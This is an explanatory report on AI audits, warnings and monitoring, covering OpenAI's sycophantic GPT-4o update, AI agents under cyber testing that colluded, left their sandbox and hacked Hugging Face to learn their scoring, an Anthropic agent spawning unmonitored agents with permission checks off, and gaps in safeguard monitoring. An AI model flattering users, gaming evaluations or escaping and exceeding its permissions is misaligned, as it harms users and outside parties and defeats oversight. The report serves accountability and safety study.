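The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, supports outside assessment but doubts that independence is enough. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. Miranda Bogen, one of its writers, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and clear rules about who is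 responsible for fixing them.

The Gujarat results support Bogen's point about a duty to fix faults, because honest audits changed little at plants that were only slightly over the limit and had little reason to fear a penalty. An industry body that tests models before release would similarly need the power to delay those that fail.

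## Do organisations act on what tests and audits find?

An honest audit prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have counted how often AI companies visibly respond to outside findings. The count can't show why a company ignored a warning or acted on it, so it helps to examine a few decisions whose history is public.

### Counting the responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors extracted the findings about frontier models and sorted them in stages:

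| Stage | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Published evaluations of frontier AI |
| Findings | 1,120 | Each distinct finding in those reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that may indicate a credible safety hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set beforehand |
| No adequate public response | 154 | No specific, proportionate and credited action by the company |

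The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so a company can't easily object that the study applies an outside standard. This probably excludes many ordinary harms, such as biased hiring advice, because the frameworks concentrate on catastrophic ones.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. A proportionate new filter would count if the company publicly described it and attributed it to the evaluator's report. Retraining the model and announcing "improved safety" would not count, because the announcement doesn't mention the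 evaluator. A statement that the company takes biosecurity seriously would not count either, because it includes no specific mitigation.

By this standard, companies gave no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 significant risks, or 86 percent. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

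### Could companies be responding in private?

A company may fix a problem without publishing the fix or saying who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 unanswered findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent. The share would reach 90 percent only if they had quietly dealt with about 136 of the 154.

In 2025, Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms before METR published its review. A study of published findings would miss problems that companies fixed before publication, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. But it may also miss findings that companies ignored, because developers can sometimes veto or redact an evaluator's report.

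The requirement to credit the evaluator is the weakest part of the coding as a measure of safety, because users are just as safe if a company found and fixed the same flaw itself. It makes more sense as a measure of accountability, because a regulator or customer who reads about a dangerous flaw needs to know whether the company has fixed it. The 86 percent is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell what happened to a finding, but much weaker evidence that companies usually do nothing.

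Other features of the study call for caution. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement. Companies had less than three months to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared on 18 November. Casper also led the best-known paper on why auditors need deeper access, and so may have been inclined to take evaluators' findings seriously.

The researchers compared how AI evaluators and oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance hold companies to account. Their comparison does not show how often findings normally lead to action. Even regulators with legal powers take no action on many findings, as when Gujarat's pollution regulator found plants only slightly over the limit.

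The Belfer Center researchers recommend, among other things, formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up. For example, a developer might have 60 days to fix each adverse finding, dispute it, or accept the risk in writing. The evaluator would then test again. Companies could still make bad decisions under such a rule, but their decisions would be known.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

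OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched a new version of GPT-4o. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

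OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's launch process did not include a test for it.

The A/B test was also a poor substitute for the expert testers' judgement, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then relied on users' approval again when deciding whether to launch. The A/B test was likely to miss the same problem as the ratings, while the expert testers were a more independent source of evidence.

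OpenAI considered holding the update back solely because of the testers' feedback, but decided to launch it because users had responded well. The company later called the launch "the wrong call", but does not name the person who made the decision.

The testers' doubts had not stopped the release, but the company acted quickly once users reacted to the model. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

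OpenAI also changed its launch process. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The company promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch
- block launches on the basis of qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests look good
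- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- announce small updates as well as large ones, with their known limitations.

The second promise deals most directly with the mistake, but it leaves open how much unease among testers should block a launch. Suppose 20 testers each have an independent 5 percent chance of disliking a harmless update. If one objection were enough to block a launch, the company would hold back about 64 percent of harmless updates, compared with about 8 percent if it took three. OpenAI could set this threshold before each round of testing, which would make it harder to explain away the testers' doubts afterwards.

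### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. The agents ran mainly on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A release gate would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its account of what staff knew and decided is unusually detailed:

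| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and began adding restrictions |
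| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led them to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the prototype |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI stopped the evaluation 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after a team first noticed the agents' behaviour.

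Two OpenAI employees had also warned top executives months earlier, according to a New York Times report republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They wrote in emails that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response.

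The executives' role is harder to establish. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for staff to raise concerns.

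The emails are good evidence that executives heard a warning and put the schedule first. They are weaker evidence that executives could have foreseen this incident, because the employees complained about monitoring in general. Large companies also receive many warnings, and people remember the ones that came true. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Executives may have ignored a persistent problem or grown used to such complaints.

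The decision to resume testing on 7 July is more damaging, according to OpenAI's own evidence. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. They fixed the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Another team had seen such messages in May, so the company had the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether testing was safe.

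The June alert was probably easier to dismiss because staff had switched off some safeguards and asked the agents to find and exploit security flaws, so signs of hacking would not have looked strange. If a written rule had required the test to stop when agents reached the internet without permission, on-call staff would not have had to judge how much hacking was too much.

Stopping in June would very likely have prevented the July attack, but might not have removed its cause. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that the cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. To remove the cause, the company would have had to investigate the training as well as repair the test environment.

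OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also argues that the safeguards in its public products, such as ChatGPT, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. However, the company had not applied those safeguards to the agents' more dangerous setting.

### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked for METR under contract. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report working at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

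They found that the attack was larger than the public had known. About 700 agents took part, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. According to Redwood Research, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing alongside the prototype, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

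SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This gives readers a good reason to trust their account of the agents.

Redwood Research states that the outside reviewers' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. Nearly all of the data they analysed came from 7 to 13 July, after the decision to resume testing. They therefore could not assess why on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, or what executives did with the employees' warnings. The public had to rely on OpenAI and journalists for that information. METR's reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, did examine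 the company's own reasoning about risk.

### What followed at OpenAI and in court

OpenAI acted forcefully once it understood what had happened. Altman said the attack had made the company pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its Astra model. The company promised stronger isolation for tests, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI could evidently stop work, despite the cost, when it considered the evidence serious enough.

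State officials want to know why OpenAI did not stop sooner. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

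The state also says that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company's answers to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

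California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain records of who decided what, which the outside investigators could not pursue.

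Employees who see a problem also need to feel safe reporting it. Three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns.

### The model that Amsterdam dropped

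Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check and then decided against using it. The city wanted it to select which welfare applications to investigate for possible error or fraud, a choice caseworkers had been making. An investigation can be intrusive, and a wrong flag puts someone who needs money under suspicion.

Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed Amsterdam's welfare AI project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city hoped its model would find problem cases better than caseworkers did and spread the burden of needless investigations fairly between groups. It left nationality and other obvious demographic details out of the model's inputs. Even so, the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants in early tests. The developers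 reduced the difference by adjusting the training data.

The city then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was still biased, but now against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers. A correction that had worked on past cases failed on new ones, and the city could learn this only by running the pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, received these results and ended the project that November. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the model well before then. Caseworkers continued to choose which applications to investigate, so any bias in their judgement remained.

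### What differed between the decisions

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face break-in | Amsterdam's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion set beforehand | A written principle, but no test for it | Staff judged alerts as they came | Fairness between groups and better results than caseworkers |
| Authority to stop | Within OpenAI, with nobody named | On-call staff and executives | A named elected official |
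| Cost of delay | Users would have kept the older version | A later release | Caseworkers would carry on as before |
| Who bore the harm | Users | Hugging Face and its customers | Welfare applicants |

Amsterdam had the clearest link between its results and its decision. The city had said what the model was for, the pilot measured whether it achieved that, and one person was accountable for the outcome. At OpenAI, testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but none of the tests it had to pass covered their concern. In the Hugging Face case, several groups each had part of the evidence, and on-call staff had to decide what it meant while the evaluation was running.

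The authority to stop a system made less difference on its own. OpenAI could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of users in about a day and halt its research prototype completely, but it used that power only after the harm was visible.

Executives may have wanted the cybersecurity tests to move quickly because a delay would have harmed the company, but the same reason can't explain the GPT-4o decision. ChatGPT already had a working version of the model, and OpenAI gives no reason why the update was urgent. An organisation can therefore override a warning even when waiting would do it little harm.

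In all three cases, most of the people at risk were outside the organisation. Amsterdam's welfare applicants had a formal body to represent them and could vote in city elections. Hugging Face could not object because it did not know that OpenAI was running a test that could affect it. Its customers did not know either, and the agents accessed five of their datasets.

### How far three cases can support this

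The cases can rule out a few simple explanations, such as that companies ignore warnings only when delay is expensive, but they can't establish how much any one factor matters because Amsterdam differed from OpenAI in too many ways. Amsterdam's city government had no competitor racing to release a better welfare model. Dutch officials also had strong political reasons to be careful after a recent national scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

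Amsterdam also gave up little by dropping its model, which was biased and no better than the caseworkers. An equally biased model that saved a lot of money would have been a harder test of the city's commitment to fairness.

Two of the three cases come from the same company, and both became public because something went wrong. OpenAI may have held back other updates after testers objected, but such decisions are rarely reported. The Belfer Center count has a similar gap because it depends on what companies publish. To measure how often warnings change decisions, an auditor would need a developer's full internal list of adverse findings, including those that led to cancellations or delays, with the date of each finding and the name of whoever decided how to respond.

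## How long does a decision to deploy stay justified?

A decision to deploy stays justified only while the assumptions behind it hold, and they may fail long before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The developer may release a new version of the model or change the instructions, tools, filters and routing around it. For example, Anthropic rewrote and retrained the biology filter on its Fable 5 model after launch to block far fewer harmless requests. It checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful ones, but an auditor's measurements from launch would apply only to the old filter. New users also bring requests that nobody tested, and attackers find ways around safeguards that used to work.

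### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the build-up of small changes to a system's settings until the system in use differs from the one assessed. Suppose the retailer approves its refund assistant in January. In February, after complaints about refusals, customer service staff instruct it to give customers the benefit of the doubt. In March, engineers let it accept photographs of damaged goods. In April, the supplier starts sending short conversations to a smaller model.

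Each change looks too minor to review. By May, however, a fraudster who sends two lines of text and a fake photograph of a broken lamp will reach a weaker model with instructions to believe them, and nobody has tested that combination.

Old settings can become dangerous too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was not monitoring any of them and found out only when one deleted many jobs.

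### Expiry conditions

The retailer can list the assumptions behind its approval and decide in advance what would end each one:

| Assumption | Expires when | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is the one in use | Anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or routing | Rerun the tests before the change goes live |
| Test cases resemble live ones | The assistant gets new products, countries or kinds of customer | Draw new test cases |
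| The second check stops nine serious errors in ten | A monthly test with planted errors finds a lower rate | Lower the cap on refunds |
| Fraudsters have no reliable trick | Fraud losses double, or a trick appears online | Hire people to attack the assistant again |
| Human agents can take over | Too few trained agents remain | Hire agents or reduce the assistant's share of the work |

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, which they call live certification. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and a material change would suspend or downgrade it until someone reviewed the change. The approval should also have a fixed end date, because the retailer will probably leave some assumptions off its list.

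### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Someone has to watch for these conditions. The retailer should measure outcomes, such as how many refunds turn out to be wrong, because the assistant can be fast and popular while making expensive mistakes. Some misuse is visible only across many requests over time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only this way, and it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers whose data is now deleted immediately would lose some privacy.

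Monitoring will miss problems that nobody thought to measure, so customers and staff need an easy way to report them. One complaint may be a misunderstanding, but 40 similar ones in a week probably indicate a fault. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Stanford HAI that AI companies' infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws "lags far behind" that of cybersecurity and software development. Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials, but the retailer also has to send each report to someone who can stop the assistant.

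That person should be available whenever the assistant is running and should not need permission from the managers who want to keep it on. They also need a way to withdraw it that the retailer has tested. If the assistant handles 12,000 refunds a week and a human agent takes ten minutes over each, replacing it takes 2,000 hours a week, or about 57 agents working 35 hours each. A retailer that has dismissed those agents can't easily use its own stop rule. It could check whether it can manage without the assistant by switching it off for an afternoon every few months and measuring how long customers wait.

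Detecting a problem can take much longer than stopping it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the contractors' access had lasted several weeks.

### How long would a doubled error rate go unnoticed?

Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's 12,000 weekly refunds contain a small error, such as a refund for the wrong item. A model update then doubles the rate to 2 percent, adding 120 errors a week. Staff could read a random sample of either 0.2 percent or 5 percent of cases. Under each plan, the retailer sets the review threshold so that chance alone triggers a review about once a year.

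| | 0.2 percent sample | 5 percent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases read each week | 24 | 600 |
| Staff time, at three minutes a case | 1.2 hours | 30 hours |
| Errors expected in a normal week | 0.24 | 6 |
| Trigger for a review | 2 errors in a week | 12 errors in a week |
| Weekly chance of a trigger after the rate doubles | 8% | 54% |
| Average delay | 12 weeks | Just under 2 weeks |
| Delay in 95 percent of cases | Up to 35 weeks | Up to 4 weeks |
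| Extra errors by then, on average | About 1,450 | About 220 |

For the smaller sample, the chance of finding no errors after the doubling is 0.98²⁴, or 61.6 percent. The chance of finding exactly one is 24 × 0.02 × 0.98²³, or 30.2 percent. The chance of finding two or more is therefore about 8.3 percent, which makes the average wait 1/0.083, or about 12 weeks. Reviewing after every error would be faster but cause a false alarm about one week in five.

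The smaller sample can still detect a collapse. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, this sample would trigger a review in about ten days on average. The larger sample takes one full-time reviewer, so the retailer has to decide whether avoiding about 1,200 small errors after each such update is worth the salary.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare, serious events. Anthropic uses AI models to monitor its internal traffic after the fact, and samples some of it at these same two rates. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2 percent. An incident confined to one transcript would have had a one-in-500 chance of being sampled.

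In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident the company had described to it, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A January incident that Anthropic found in August had gone unnoticed even longer. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

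Wider coverage helps only if the later steps work. Anthropic's monitors pass their alerts through a second filter, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. Mowshowitz notes that this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

### The eleven-month classifier gap

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that recognise and block certain content, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

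Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those companies could not have screened out even people seeking known types of chemical or biological weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers left no record of dangerous requests for anyone to review.

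The gap ended in the same month as the tip about the access key, and both involved the same platforms. The tip may have led Anthropic to the wider problem, but The Next Web's account does not connect the two discoveries.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found a few conversations whose content could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clear misuse.

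This is reassuring, but the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous conversations. Reading random unflagged transcripts would add little. Even if staff read 30,000 and found nothing, there could be up to about 13,300 harmful exchanges among the 133 million, by the rule of three. Anthropic could get better evidence by mixing in known harmful examples and measuring how many the model caught.

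Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. That report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low. The higher rating makes sense even though the company found no clear misuse, because a missing safeguard raises the risk whether or not anyone exploits it. An outside reviewer might have asked which traffic the classifiers covered, but METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research.

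Anthropic also said that finding the gap made it think other such problems were more likely to have gone unnoticed. It has already found one, in the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. According to Mowshowitz, the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### Safeguards need their own checks

Even excellent classifiers could not have protected these platforms, because the platforms' traffic never reached the classifiers. A company therefore needs to test whether a safeguard runs everywhere it should, as well as how accurate it is.

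One easy check is to compare the number of requests the models answer with the number the classifiers examine. The feedback platforms carried about 12 million exchanges a month, and the classifiers neither blocked nor logged any of them. A daily comparison should have exposed the difference almost immediately. Staff could also set the classifiers to block a harmless test request, send that request through every route into the model, and raise an alarm if the model answers. The alarm has to run separately from the classifiers so that one setting can't disable both.

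Companies still need to test safeguards against new attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. Between April and September, it compared the system's results with those of outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic considers its goal of matching or beating those participants complete. But an attack on a working classifier would not reveal that the company had switched it off elsewhere.

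A second safeguard can find what the first one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers ask Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June, they have also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

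Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much harm both would miss. A 1 percent false-positive rate would produce 120,000 false flags from 12 million harmless exchanges. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the method as an additional layer, but it too needs a check that it is running.

### Annual audits and the pace of releases

The eleven-month gap could have fallen between two annual audits. Models change even faster: if a developer releases a major model every 110 days and an auditor examines one on the day it comes out, that model will be the developer's newest for only 30 percent of the year.

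An auditor who examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have had no results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were all released by mid-July. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. The audit criteria also changed. Anthropic brought three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July, so an auditor checking whether the company followed its policy would have to apply different versions to different months.

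An annual audit remains useful for things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of each check to the pace of change:

| What the auditor examines | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, release procedures | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases, serious incidents | When they happen |
| Model behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Continuously, with automated tools |

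An annual report should therefore state which of its conclusions depend on a particular model or setting. After a new release, readers could then keep relying on a finding about the board's powers while treating the old test scores as out of date.

### Continuous auditing

Other fields offer precedents for assurance that continues between audits. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls at all times, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, updated after material changes.

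The amount of review work depends heavily on which changes count as material, and there is no consensus on this for AI. Suppose a developer changes its settings ten times a week, or 520 times a year, and each review takes 40 hours, as at the bank. If 5 percent of the changes are material, the reviews take 1,040 hours a year, less than one reviewer's time. If half are material, the reviews take 10,400 hours a year and require almost eight reviewers. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes, but a developer that can label its own changes minor could avoid most reviews.

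Automated tests can reduce this cost by running after every change, so that people investigate only unusual results. But the tests will need updating as attackers learn new methods and developers learn what the auditor measures.

A more serious danger is that auditors come to depend on the company's own data feeds. An auditor connected to Anthropic's classifier log in 2025 would have received no alerts from the feedback platforms for eleven months, as if nobody had misused them. Checking the feed every minute would not have helped, because the flag that disabled the safeguard also stopped the log.

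Auditors need some evidence that does not come through the controls they are auditing. They could send unannounced test requests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. They could also compare the monitoring totals with records kept for other purposes, such as invoices from the companies that supply contractors. Brundage and colleagues would combine automated monitoring with periodic deep assessments, and an auditor could use those assessments to ask staff which systems send no data to the monitoring feed.
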